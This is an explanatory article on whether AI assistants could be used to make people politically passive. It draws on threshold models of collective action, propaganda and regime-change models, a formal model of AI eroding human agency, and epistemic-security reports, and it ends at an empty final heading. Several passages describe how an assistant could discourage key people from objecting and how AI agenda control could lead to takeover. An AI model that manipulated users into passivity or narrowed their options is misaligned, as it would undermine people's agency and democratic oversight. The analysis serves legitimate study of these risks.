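# Could AI be used to make people politically passive?

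## What it would mean to pacify people with AI

Political pacification by AI is the possible use of artificial intelligence to make people less willing or able to resist a decision or whoever is behind it. The worry overlaps with older ones about propaganda, surveillance and addictive media. But unlike a propagandist, someone who wants people to be passive does not need them to agree, as long as those who disagree do nothing. The tools are mostly chatbots and assistants, which people now use to write, look things up and think through problems. Philosophers, political scientists and policy researchers have written about related ideas under names such as disempowerment, autonomy and cognitive liberty.

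Suppose a national regulator is about to license a new AI system, and twelve of its analysts think the licence is a mistake. All twelve use an assistant that the agency bought to summarise files and draft memos. One analyst asks it how to lodge a formal objection. The reply is accurate. It explains the procedure, adds that the last nine objections changed nothing, estimates that hers would take eleven weeks of work, and offers a short note for the file instead. She accepts the note. Over the next month, her colleagues ask similar questions, get similar replies and make similar choices. All twelve still think the licence is a mistake, but none of them lodges an objection, although a decision like this used to draw five or six, and the regulator grants the licence.

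The analysts have lost some of their political agency, which is a person's ability and readiness to form political aims and act on them, alone or with others. The fall in objections is demobilisation, a fall in political action among people whose opinions may not have changed. Its opposite, mobilisation, means getting people to act on views they already hold. Persuasion means changing what people believe or prefer, rather than what they do, and the assistant persuaded nobody about the licence. Pacification means deliberately reducing people's motivation or ability to resist, without physical force. The episode therefore counts as pacification only if somebody wanted the objections to stop, which the story leaves open.

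Persuasion and demobilisation overlap slightly, because an analyst who comes to think that objecting is futile has acquired a new belief. But that belief is about what her own action would achieve, not about the licence, so an opinion poll on the licence would not detect it.

People lose heart in this way without any AI. In 2021, ideas42, a behavioural-design organisation, worked with an advocacy group whose members were sending fewer letters to state and city policymakers. One member said, "It feels like I just keep writing letters and nothing changes." This is one remark from a set of interviews, and members also complained of too many emails, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from discouragement.

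The scenario of an official consulting an AI assistant also has a real example. Oliver Marsh's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (AlgorithmWatch, 2026) reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has spoken of using chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking. In response to a freedom of information request, his ministry said that he does not use them "in his capacity as Digital Minister". Because the ministry denies any official use, outsiders will find it hard to check the effects.

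### Three ways to get a quiet office

Quite different causes could have produced the silence at the regulator, and writing on the subject often runs them together.

One possibility is deliberate pacification, where somebody (a minister, the vendor, or a faction inside the agency) arranged for the assistant to show the discouraging figures whenever staff asked about objections. A single line in the assistant's configuration might be enough to do this.

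AI could also make people passive as a by-product of serving another goal. Suppose a vendor tunes an assistant to save its users time. The assistant may then steer them towards writing a note for the file instead of an objection, because a note is quicker, even though nobody wanted fewer objections. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) draws on earlier studies to describe a slower risk, that citizens who let language models form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and a weaker capacity to reason for themselves. In *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, Courtney Radsch (2026) focuses on the commercial motive. She argues that a handful of companies sell products that monetise attention and shape emotion, and she blames market concentration, business models that depend on surveillance, and the lack of enforceable rights to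 freedom of thought. Her essay is commentary and does not measure political action.

*Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges*, a law-journal article, compares AI with rising autocracies as challenges to human choice and agency. The comparison holds for some of the effects but is much weaker for the motives, since an autocrat wants conformity for its own sake and a software company mostly wants customers to come back.

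In the remaining case, people lose power but are as motivated as ever. All twelve analysts file their objections, and nothing happens, because the agency no longer needs their signatures or their work. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a post on a personal blog, uses history to explain the general fear. Medieval peasants had enormous leverage because they grew all the food, but they were too poor, illiterate and scattered to coordinate and use it. People in industrial societies have the leverage and can coordinate. After advanced AI, people might be literate and in constant contact but have nothing to withdraw, because the economy would run without them. A forum post, *The window for political revolution is closing soon*, concludes that those in power could then no longer need to keep the public satisfied. Both posts are about people losing power in a future economy, not becoming passive,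 and their arguments are close to what others call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence by small steps as AI replaces people.

How to get people objecting again depends on why they stopped. If somebody rigged the assistant, exposing that person may work. If people stopped because the product was tuned for convenience, redesigning it may work. If objections no longer have any effect, encouraging people to object won't help.

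### Power over and power to

Philosophers have two terms, "power over" and "power to", that describe part of what it would mean to pacify people. One person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, uses these terms in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) to ask what people mean when they say that AI might disempower humanity.

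Power over someone does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. He calls illegitimate power over others "domination" and the loss of the power to build a flourishing life "incapacitation". He uses "disenfranchisement" only when humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

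Given this distinction, the premise that AI systems will gain a great deal of power to do things does not establish that humans will lose power. Domination has what Bales calls a dual nature, meaning that if one party dominates, another is necessarily dominated. But one party can gain power to do things without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich and powerful while giving thousands of patients more power to live as they like. To conclude that humans will lose power, one must also show either that AI systems will gain power over people or that the way they acquire and use their capacities will deprive others of power.

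In the regulator example, these terms distinguish three cases. Deliberate pacification is an exercise of power over the analysts, though it can leave their formal power to object intact. Passivity as a by-product also leaves that power intact, but it doesn't require anyone to exercise power over them. When the agency stops needing its analysts, they lose the power to affect the outcome but not the will to resist. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* makes a related point when it distinguishes autonomy from the mere absence of external impediments. On that view, an analyst may have lost some autonomy even if nothing stops her from objecting.

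The closest Bales comes to discussing pacification is a footnote in which he follows the political theorist Steven Lukes in observing that one can exercise power by shaping people's preferences and beliefs to suit one's own interests. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues. Pacification is similar but requires less, since the pacifier need not change the target's preferences about the decision.

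He also identifies when an AI system would have a motive to neutralise people. Very weak systems could not do it, and very strong ones might have no reason to, since humans would neither threaten them nor have labour worth taking. Any motive would lie between these extremes, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, though he leaves open whether that zone exists. Within it, force may be a poor choice because people would retaliate, perhaps by trying to shut the system down and perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Bales takes this mainly as a reason to expect trade, though he allows that systems might instead use economic levers and social manipulation. He considers the case for radical disempowerment still speculative and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

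Bales considers only AI systems that seize power, but the reasoning about motive also applies fairly easily to humans. A government or a company has reason to pacify people only while they can still get in its way.

### Who would do it, and to whom

The possible authors are a state, a company, a small group and an AI system acting on goals of its own.

States have the longest record of wanting quiet populations. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI cuts the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and links such technologies to self-censorship and limited political engagement. Much of that effect comes from fear, which is not quite the same as pacification. A citizen who keeps silent because of a camera may be as angry as before and may act as soon as the camera fails, but someone who has concluded that objecting is a waste of time has no reason to start objecting again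 just because the camera is off.

A small group might be tempted to skip pacification altogether, since a leader who can replace officials with AI doesn't need to discourage them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton", without human officials who might refuse orders. It also mentions AI companions that cultivate intimacy and then exploit it, which any of the four actors might use.

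Some writers would leave the AI system off the list. Giovanola argues in *AI and Democratic Citizenship* that AI systems do not act by themselves and that their effects on democracy result from the choices of those who design, develop, deploy and govern them. This is a sensible default for today's assistants, but it is less conclusive for the systems that concern Bales, which pursue goals over long periods with little supervision.

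As for the targets, an author with limited means would hardly try to discourage everybody. Some people are pivotal: their abstention would stop others from acting, or they hold a post from which they can block a decision. The obvious candidates are

- staff at AI laboratories, who can refuse work or disclose what they know;
- officials, soldiers and legislators, who can withhold a signature, an act of obedience or a vote;
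- journalists and organisers, through whom other people learn that there is something to resist and that they would not be alone;
- maintainers of key software, the often small teams that keep widely used programs running and decide which changes go in.

When a few people abstain, the effect depends on other people's thresholds, meaning how many others must already be acting before each person joins. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* of its research describes the use of AI by people with power as an important but under-considered way that AI could affect democracies. AlgorithmWatch is referring to models' biases entering laws and policy. AI could also discourage the people with power who use it, which would leave even less trace in the text of a law.

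This would matter beyond one office because it affects epistemic security and the concentration of power. Epistemic security is a society's capacity to produce, share and act on reliable information, protected against attack and decay. The analysts had reliable information throughout but stopped acting on it. Concentration of power is a state in which a few people or systems make decisions that others can no longer check. If nobody uses an agency's objection procedure, the agency moves towards that state even if the procedure stays in force.

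### The autonomy paradox

The assistant that talked the analysts out of objecting could as easily have drafted their objections. Chris Anderson and Elena Pro of the London School of Economics call this two-sidedness the "autonomy paradox" in an article in *Perspectives on Politics*, whose abstract appears in LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). They start from decades of research which found that citizens struggle with information, rely on mental shortcuts and face barriers to taking part. AI tools seem suited to fixing these problems, but they also interpret information, put views into words and affect what other people see. They therefore influence both how people form political judgements and their capacity to act on them.

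The paradox can run in two directions. AI can make it easier to participate in politics while making people's political judgement less independent. Visible political activity may well increase in this case, with more people writing to their representatives, though the letters are less their own. Or AI can help people reflect carefully on what they want while limiting their ability to act on it effectively. Only this second case resembles the regulator, where people know what they want but don't act on it.

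One of the paper's examples is an AI-assisted letter to a politician. According to *LSE uuring*, a report by the Estonian broadcaster ERR, the paper argues that such a letter reflects the citizen's thoughts together with the system's training data, design choices and statistical patterns, and that the boundary is often blurred even for the sender. Pro worries that if citizens cannot tell where their own reasoning ends, it becomes unclear what it means for an institution to represent the popular will. Anderson goes further and sees a deeper problem than manipulation, which is that people lose the ability to know whether a political opinion is their own.

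That complaint is different from pacification and arguably more radical, but it is also a conceptual claim. The article offers a framework and a research agenda for finding out when AI supports citizens and when it substitutes for them, so it doesn't show how often either happens. It does give a reason to distrust any general verdict on a tool, because it predicts that the same system will produce different outcomes across political tasks, depending on how citizens use it.

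Others emphasize who runs the tool. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) examines "cyborg propaganda", in which real people share coordinated messages that AI helps to produce. It considers the objection that these people become mere proxies, and the reply that they may be trading individual expression for collective impact, as workers do in a union. AI could help people write persuasively when they lack the education to do so, or help dissidents word their opposition to evade censors. On this view, much depends on how the hub that coordinates the messages is governed. If decisions are made by consensus among the members, they gain real political influence.

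### Five conditions for a realistic case

The same AI assistant could lead people to raise more objections or fewer, so the existence of a capable and popular one proves little about pacification. A realistic case of pacification has to meet five conditions, and strong evidence for one cannot make up for the absence of another.

1. The influence reaches the target. For the general public this is increasingly plausible. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reports LSE figures according to which 20.3% of Britons use chatbots to look for information about politics, while 24.6% get political information from the AI summaries in Google's search results. Such figures do not show whether the few people whose refusal would matter are among them, or whether they consult a chatbot about the decision in question.

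2. It lowers motivation. The target must care less, expect less from acting, or feel less able to act. A shift in opinion about the policy itself is persuasion, and a person who has changed sides has no resistance left to weaken.

3. Costly action falls as a result. By costly action is meant something that takes time, money or risk, such as filing the objection, joining the strike or resigning. Feeling deflated after a conversation is cheap, and plenty of deflated people turn up anyway. The fall must also come from the influence and not from a busy month or an overfull inbox.

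4. The effect lasts. It has to last at least until the decision is beyond recall. An effect that fades overnight might still suffice if the person returns to the same assistant every morning, so the durability of one conversation and the durability of a habit are separate questions.

5. It escapes notice or countermeasures. Colleagues compare notes, journalists investigate and legislators pass laws. The European Union's AI Act bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour, as CETE-P's *Democracy in AI Mediated Environments* (2026) explains. Designers can also offer several options in place of one recommendation, make AI help optional, and add friction that keeps people engaged, all of which *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* recommends. But a regulator might struggle to call the assistant's reply deceptive when every statement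 in it was true. The Act's transparency rules, which ERR also describes, require systems to tell users when they are dealing with AI. The twelve analysts knew that already.

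## Formal models of how discouraging a few people can stop many

Someone who wanted to keep the regulator's twelve analysts quiet might not have to discourage all of them. If some analysts object only when colleagues do, discouraging one or two could silence the rest. Economists and sociologists have used mathematical models to study this kind of dependence since the 1960s, mostly to explain strikes, riots and revolutions.

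The usual starting point is the free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a town charges an unfair fee, and each of its 1,000 residents would save $100 if the council dropped it. Writing a letter of complaint takes $5 worth of effort and raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Each letter is worth $100 to the residents together but only ten cents to its writer, who would also save $100 if other people's letters succeeded. If everyone reasons like this, nobody writes, even though they all want the fee dropped. Olson concluded that large groups rarely act on a shared interest unless somebody coerces the members or rewards those who take part.

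Most members of a large group are already inactive, so anyone hoping to pacify it only has to stop the few who would act anyway and those who would follow them.

### One person at each threshold

Olson's residents all weigh the same costs and benefits and reach the same decision. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) objected that accounts of this kind work only if everyone has the same preferences, and he built a model in which preferences differ. Each person joins once turnout reaches her threshold, the point at which she thinks the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons, since one may care little and have nothing to lose while the other cares a great deal and fears for her job. Granovetter expects untenured teachers, for example, to have higher thresholds for striking than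 tenured ones.

His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot could start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person at 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person at 2. This continues until all 100 people are rioting.

If the threshold of the person at 1 rises to 2, the person at 0 still breaks the window, but nobody else will join a crowd of one. The riot ends with one participant, because two people are waiting for a second rioter and the other 97 need at least three rioters before they join. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and this one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

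He writes the process as $r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$, where $r(t)$ is the share of the group taking part at time $t$ and $F(x)$ is the share of people whose thresholds are $x$ or lower. In each round, everyone whose threshold is at or below the current turnout joins in. The process stops when turnout no longer changes, which happens when $F(r) = r$.

Raising anyone else's threshold by one also stops the crowd at that person. If the person with threshold $k$ moves to $k+1$, the people with thresholds from 0 to $k-1$ still join, which makes $k$ participants. Everyone left needs at least $k+1$ participants before joining, so the crowd stops at $k$. An attacker who discourages the person at 40 therefore limits the crowd to 40 people, and discouraging the person at 0 keeps anyone from acting.

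An attacker therefore gains most by discouraging people who would move early. But in a crowd like this one, the attacker hardly needs to choose well, because discouraging one person at random still cuts turnout from 100 to an average of 49.5.

Suppose that six of the regulator's twelve analysts have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for filing an objection, and the other six would never file one. A single conversation with the assistant could then take the office from six objections to none. It would only have to raise the boldest analyst's threshold from 0 to 1, so that she waits for a colleague to object first. An estimate that objecting would take eleven weeks' work might do that, since it would make objecting seem more burdensome to her.

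### Two people at each threshold

How alarming this is depends on how many people in real groups share each threshold. Suppose another crowd of 100 has two people at each threshold from 0 to 49. If an attacker raises any one person's threshold by one, everybody still acts, because someone else still has the original threshold. Even if the attacker stops one person from ever acting, the other 99 still act. But if the attacker raises the thresholds of both people at 0, nobody acts, although the other 98 people's thresholds haven't changed.

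| What the attacker does | Turnout with one person at each threshold, 0 to 99 | Turnout with two people at each threshold, 0 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Raises one person at threshold 1 by one | 1 | 100 |
| Raises one random person by one | 49.5 on average | 100 |
| Raises everyone at threshold 0 by one | 0 | 0 |
| Raises everyone by one | 0 | 0 |

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a cascade to reach everybody. At every level of turnout $L$ short of the whole group, more than $L$ people must have thresholds of $L$ or lower. The surplus over $L$ is the number of people whose thresholds an attacker must raise above $L$ to stop the movement at $L$ participants. With one person at each threshold, the surplus is always one. With two at each threshold, it starts at two and grows with turnout, so an attacker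 would have to raise the thresholds of twelve people to stop the movement at ten participants.

Targeting a few people can therefore stop a movement that has barely enough willing people, but it fails against one that has more than enough, except at the very beginning. The attacker also has to know people's thresholds. In the paired crowd, an attacker who knows the two instigators needs two conversations, while one who picks two people at random has one chance in 4,950 of finding both. Opinions are a poor guide to thresholds, because the angriest analyst may be the one with the most to lose. The operator of an AI assistant might be better informed than most attackers, since people tell an assistant what they are thinking of doing.

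The bottom row of the table shows a method that doesn't require that knowledge. A message that reaches everyone and raises every threshold by one stops both crowds, because it leaves no instigators. An assistant that the whole office uses could in principle do this without singling anybody out. But this method fails against people who are more than barely willing to go first. Granovetter allows for thresholds below zero, which he interprets as degrees of radicalism that all lead to the same action. Someone with a threshold of −10 would still be an instigator after it rose by one.

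### Luck, friends and second thoughts

Crowds can also fail to riot without anyone discouraging them. Granovetter supposes that a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. By chance, 37% of these crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody ready to follow a single person. So about half of them end with at most one rioter, although the city has not changed. An unusually quiet office may likewise be quiet by chance, rather than because someone pacified it.

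The spread of thresholds can matter as much as their average. Granovetter also models 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varies only the standard deviation. While it stays below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just above that value, the number jumps to nearly 100. Making people more alike in their willingness to act could therefore keep most of them from protesting, even if their average willingness stayed the same.

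All this assumes that everyone sees everyone else and gives each person equal weight. Granovetter relaxes the assumption by letting friends count double. Someone who will join once half the crowd is rioting would normally hold back at 48 rioters out of 100. But if she has 20 friends there and 15 of them are rioting, she counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. In his simulations, such ties mostly don't make up for a gap in the thresholds, and the crowd with a gap at 1 rarely gets beyond five to ten rioters. In the crowd without a gap, ties are more likely to stop the riot from spreading, and for most of the settings he tried the most common result is a single rioter.

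Macy and Evtushenko question a different assumption, that people never act before enough others have acted to meet their threshold and always act afterwards. They replace this rule with a probability of acting, which is 50% at the threshold, falls towards 0% below it and rises towards 100% above it. At their main setting, people deviate from the strict rule about 3% of the time. They then run Granovetter's bell-curve crowd at the critical width. Under the strict rule, nearly everyone joins in a quarter of the 100-person crowds, and the rest fail. With the small amount of randomness, everyone joins in every crowd within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually acts before their threshold is met and brings the count up to the next person's threshold.

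This is reassuring about large movements. Removing a few links from a big, willing crowd may only delay it, and an attacker would do better to lower everyone's interest. But randomness doesn't always restore turnout. When Macy and Evtushenko add it to the evenly spread crowd with one gap, average turnout stays near half.

Small groups remain fragile. In the bell-curve crowd of 1,000, participation spreads to everyone within ten rounds, but with ten people the outcome is still almost as unpredictable after 100 rounds as it is under the strict rule. In a smaller group, the gaps between people's thresholds are wider and there are fewer chances for someone to act before their threshold is met. Macy and Evtushenko therefore advise leaders of small groups to make sure that everyone turns up, "especially the instigators". Many of the people best placed to resist AI work in groups of about this size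 and face deadlines. Twelve analysts with a month to object, for example, are much closer to the ten-person case than a street protest is.

### Making discontent look rare

The attacker could instead leave people's thresholds alone and change how many others they think are taking part. In the crowd with one person at each threshold, hiding the first broken window from everyone else stops the riot at one person. The paired crowd is again harder to stop. If people see only half of those taking part, all 100 still join in the end, but if they see only a third, the riot stops at two. China's censorship of calls to organise fits this logic.

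The economist Timur Kuran bases his theory of revolution on the difference between what people want and what they show. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, observes that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. Each person who hides her view makes the opposition look weaker, which gives others more reason to hide theirs. In *Now out of Never*, his 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, he argues that people misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed, and so gave governments they despised "an aura of invincibility".

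Someone who wants to keep people passive could exploit this by telling them, truthfully or not, that hardly anyone else objects. But the resulting quiet can end suddenly, because the discontent remains. In Kuran's account, even a trivial event can bring down a government that seemed unshakeable by making the opposition look slightly larger. A person who believes that objecting is useless may be harder to rouse than one who believes she is alone, because seeing one other objector is enough to disprove the second belief.

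The demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, are the standard example of such a reversal. Mass protest had been unheard of there since the state crushed a revolt of 500,000 people in 1953. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) describes how people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September 1989. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

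*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, political scientist Susanne Lohmann's 1994 study of 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991, interprets them as an informational cascade. People had private impressions of how bad the regime was but could not compare them. Each march made some of these impressions public. The size of the crowd gave people who stayed at home evidence about the regime, and it also protected anyone who joined.

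In Granovetter's model, the best people to discourage are the instigators, because nobody else will act without them. But if bystanders treat turnout as evidence about the government, they learn little from a march of known radicals, who would march against almost any government, and much more from a march of cautious, ordinary people. An attacker who believed in informational cascades might therefore leave the radicals alone and concentrate on keeping moderates at home.

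The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp criticizes Lohmann's interpretation. He considers the assumptions of her formal model unrealistic and prefers surveys of the protesters. He concludes from surveys from 1990 that the protesters overestimated their chances of changing the regime, though people questioned after a successful revolution may well remember more confidence than they had. If Opp is right, some protesters marched because they were too optimistic, and accurate information could have kept them at home. A chatbot that gave every would-be protester a realistic estimate of the odds might then reduce protest without saying anything false.

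### When manipulation helps the ruler

People who expect propaganda can discount it, so it is not obvious that propaganda helps a ruler. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, by the economist Chris Edmond (2013), analyses this problem with a model in which citizens can overthrow a regime only if enough of them take part in an uprising. They don't know exactly how strong the regime is, and it can pay for propaganda that, taken at face value, makes it look stronger than it is.

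In a simplified version, the regime has strength $\theta$ and exaggerates it by $m$, which reduces the regime's payoff more as $m$ grows. Each citizen receives a slightly different impression of $\theta + m$ and joins the uprising if that impression is below a cut-off. The regime falls if enough people join to overcome its strength. Citizens cannot observe $m$, but they know the regime's incentives and take them into account.

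Propaganda can work even on such wary people. Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, show why for a family of models that includes Edmond's. When the cost of exaggeration rises in proportion to its size, regimes of middling strength all exaggerate up to the same apparent strength. Very strong regimes don't need to exaggerate, and for very weak ones the cost would exceed the benefit. A citizen who gets a favourable impression then cannot tell whether the regime is strong or only exaggerating, and that doubt is enough to keep some people at home.

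Edmond finds that the ruler's advantage depends on how precise each source of information is and how many sources there are. With a fixed number of sources, the regime becomes harder to overthrow once each source is precise enough, because people's impressions then lie close together and a small exaggeration moves many of them across the cut-off at once. Adding sources increases both the total amount of information and the effort needed to manipulate it. This makes the regime easier to overthrow, unless there are strong economies of scale in information control, so that distorting many sources takes little more effort than distorting one.

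Edmond wrote before chatbots, but his conditions apply fairly well to them. A population that gets clear answers from one or two assistants resembles the case that favours the ruler. So does one that uses dozens of apps running on the same underlying model, because a single change to that model would alter them all. A population that also talks to colleagues, reads several newspapers and uses assistants from competing companies looks more like the case that favours citizens. On this reasoning, the number of independent sources matters more than how good any one of them is.

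Kyriazis and Lou add that the effect of manipulation depends on how much sacrifice resistance requires. Suppose that even the smallest exaggeration has a noticeable downside for the regime. When resistance requires little sacrifice, regimes still manipulate, but this saves no additional regimes. When it requires great sacrifice, they don't manipulate. Manipulation saves regimes only in between. If this carries over to an office, a pacifier would gain little by discouraging people from signing a petition, and might not need to discourage people whose only option is to leak documents and risk prison. Formal objections and strikes are more likely to lie in the middle range.

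The result changes if the first small exaggeration takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk, in which case manipulation always helps some regimes survive. A discouraging line in an assistant's configuration takes a minute to write, so AI might bring the real world nearer to that case. But the risk of exposure doesn't fall just because the writing is quick.

How suspicious people are also matters. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) adds activists whose presence is uncertain and an opposition that spreads counterpropaganda. It includes a benchmark case in which citizens don't notice the manipulation, with the caveat that this may overstate how well propaganda works. People reading a state newspaper know whose side it is on, but they may not ask that about software their employer bought to summarise files. The benchmark could therefore be less of an exaggeration for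 AI assistants than for newspapers.

### Counting who can still decide

A newer model concerns whether anyone could resist at all, whereas the models above concern people who could but might not. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to describe how people might lose control of collective decisions to AI. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation.

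Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a matter if they agree. A coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. On a licensing panel of five officials who decide by majority, any three form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

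They identify three mechanisms by which AI could change these quantities.

- Human disenfranchisement takes people out of the decision. If the agency cuts the panel to three officials, two are enough to decide.
- AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a say. If two of the five seats go to AI systems, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one of them consists entirely of humans.
- Agenda control leaves all five officials in their seats, but an AI system determines which options reach them.

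In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control as the most subtle of the three, because people would not know about the options the system had left out. Agenda control is also the closest to what the regulator's assistant did, although under full agenda control the analyst would never have heard of the objection procedure.

The main mathematical result is that the erosion has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Nothing can then pass unless every member of that group agrees, and nobody else's agreement is necessary. A human clique would fit this definition as well as a group of AI systems would, so identifying the kind of takeover requires knowing who belongs to the coalition.

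Boudreaux thinks people could not get out of this state because the AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and that organisations check whether they could still restore human control. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess what happens to human decision-making when organisations deploy new AI models.

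This model has a large gap as a model of pacification because its three metrics describe who is able to decide, but not whether they will. If the five officials kept their seats and saw every option, but had all concluded that voting against a licence was pointless, the coalitions would be unchanged and the metrics would show no loss of agency. One warning sign Boudreaux mentions in the interview, how often people override an AI's recommendation, comes closer to measuring whether people will use their power to decide. But overrides can also become rarer because the recommendations have improved.

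The coalition model helps identify pivotal people. If it takes three votes to reject a licence and all five officials oppose it, someone trying to make them passive has to discourage three of them. If exactly three oppose it, discouraging one is enough. As in Granovetter's square, a surplus of willing people protects the group.

### The push itself

In each of these results, the modeller assumes the initial discouragement. Granovetter himself raises one person's threshold from 1 to 2 in his example, and he says explicitly that he takes preferences as given and does not ask where they come from. Macy and Evtushenko point out that his article also contained no empirical test. The models can therefore show that slightly discouraging the right person would be enough to stop a group, but not whether a conversation with an AI system discourages anyone even slightly, or whether it does so for the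 kind of person who would have gone first.

Testing this would require asking people how many colleagues they would want beside them before filing an objection, having some of them consult an assistant, and then seeing who files. The assistant could raise or lower their thresholds. One that drafts the objection in ten minutes makes filing easier and so probably lowers the threshold. In the thin crowd, moving one person's threshold from 2 back to 1 is enough to bring out all 100.

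## Arguments from epistemic security

Threshold models assume some initial discouragement, and writers on epistemic security and related risks suggest several ways AI could cause it. AI could affect what people notice, whom they believe, which ideas they are willing to be publicly associated with, and whether anyone reads what they send in. These arguments rest mostly on workshop scenarios, analogies and a few real incidents, so they are better evidence of how people could become passive than of how often it happens.

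### Four weaknesses in the supply of information

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, start from the premise that a democracy needs reliable information to coordinate collective action. They had pandemics and climate change in mind, and ran workshops on invented crises to find out what hinders such coordination. But people who want to resist a decision have much the same needs as people who want to contain a virus. Both have to learn about the problem in time and believe that others will do their part.

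Scarce attention is one weakness in a society's epistemic security. People have access to more information than they can read, so they may miss essential facts, and anyone competing for their attention has a reason to sacrifice accuracy to get it. Someone who misses the notice of a deadline for objections won't object in time, which has the same effect as giving up.

Adversaries and "blunderers", who do harm without meaning to, can also interfere more easily than in the past. A third problem is that closed groups form quickly and reject information that challenges their views. Two groups that oppose the same licence may then disbelieve each other's reports and count only their own members when deciding whether enough people are acting.

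Finally, technology makes it harder to judge which sources deserve trust. If people's trust in a source no longer depends on how reliable it is, a true report that forty people have already objected may not persuade anyone else to join them.

In the 2022 magazine article *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger explains why such interference might work. People who are short of time rely on mental shortcuts. They are more inclined to believe something if many others seem to believe it, and they check whether the people close to them agree. Automated accounts can exploit the first shortcut by making a view look more popular than it is. The existence of deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) also lets people dismiss genuine recordings. Seger notes that claims about faked videos have helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister. She also suggests that alarming messages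 about a nuclear threat could be used to distract people from something else, and states have run distraction campaigns before.

Most of the real incidents in this literature involve too much action, which makes it hard to apply to pacification. In 2017, two men shouting on a London underground platform set off a stampede at Oxford Circus, and false reports of gunshots on Twitter made it worse. In 2019, rumours on WhatsApp led customers of Metro Bank to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, adds the riots that followed false stories about the attacker in Southport, England, in 2024. Someone who degrades public information to make people passive could cause a riot instead. Doubt about whom to believe seems more likely to keep people at home than a rumour of immediate danger, but these cases don't test that.

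### What the reports propose

Seger and colleagues want to make it harder to spread false or unsupported claims and easier to recognise trustworthy sources. They also recommend promoting reliable information that people need to make decisions, monitoring for hostile campaigns during crises, and mapping how information flows through a society so that experts can look for weak points as an adversary would. They warn against addressing each threat separately, because a fix for one weakness can make another worse.

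*Epistemic security 2029* (2025), a later paper by the British think tank Demos, applies the idea to the United Kingdom. It blames epistemic insecurity on mass digitisation, weakened news organisations, foreign influence and gaps in regulation. It recommends that the government reassess the threats, make somebody clearly responsible for dealing with them, update regulation, support domestic news and protect elections. Protecting elections includes better protection for candidates against online threats and intimidation, which would help keep people in public life when others want them out.

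In September 2025, Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security brought together 30 experts to work through four imaginary crises. In one of them, hostile states spend months undermining confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible stories. When small thefts from accounts then come to light, people take them as proof of a cover-up, and deepfakes of trusted financial figures help turn worry into a bank run. The experts found seven areas for intervention common to all four crises, including local news, media literacy, labels that show where content came from, and crisis procedures for online platforms.

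Seger reports that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics resembling the Southport riots. This is some evidence that the method finds real weaknesses, though the assessment comes from the organisers themselves. A scenario can show that a chain of events is possible without showing that it is likely.

Most of these measures would not catch the regulator's assistant, because the analysts knew it was an AI system and its replies were accurate. Stronger local news might do more, because a reporter could find out that staff had stopped objecting and tell them they were not alone.

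People can also lose heart without an adversary discouraging them. Perry writes in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots* that the British public feels powerless about digital change and has lost faith in the government's ability to deal with it. If she is right, it would take less effort to make the British public politically passive.

### Tools built to persuade

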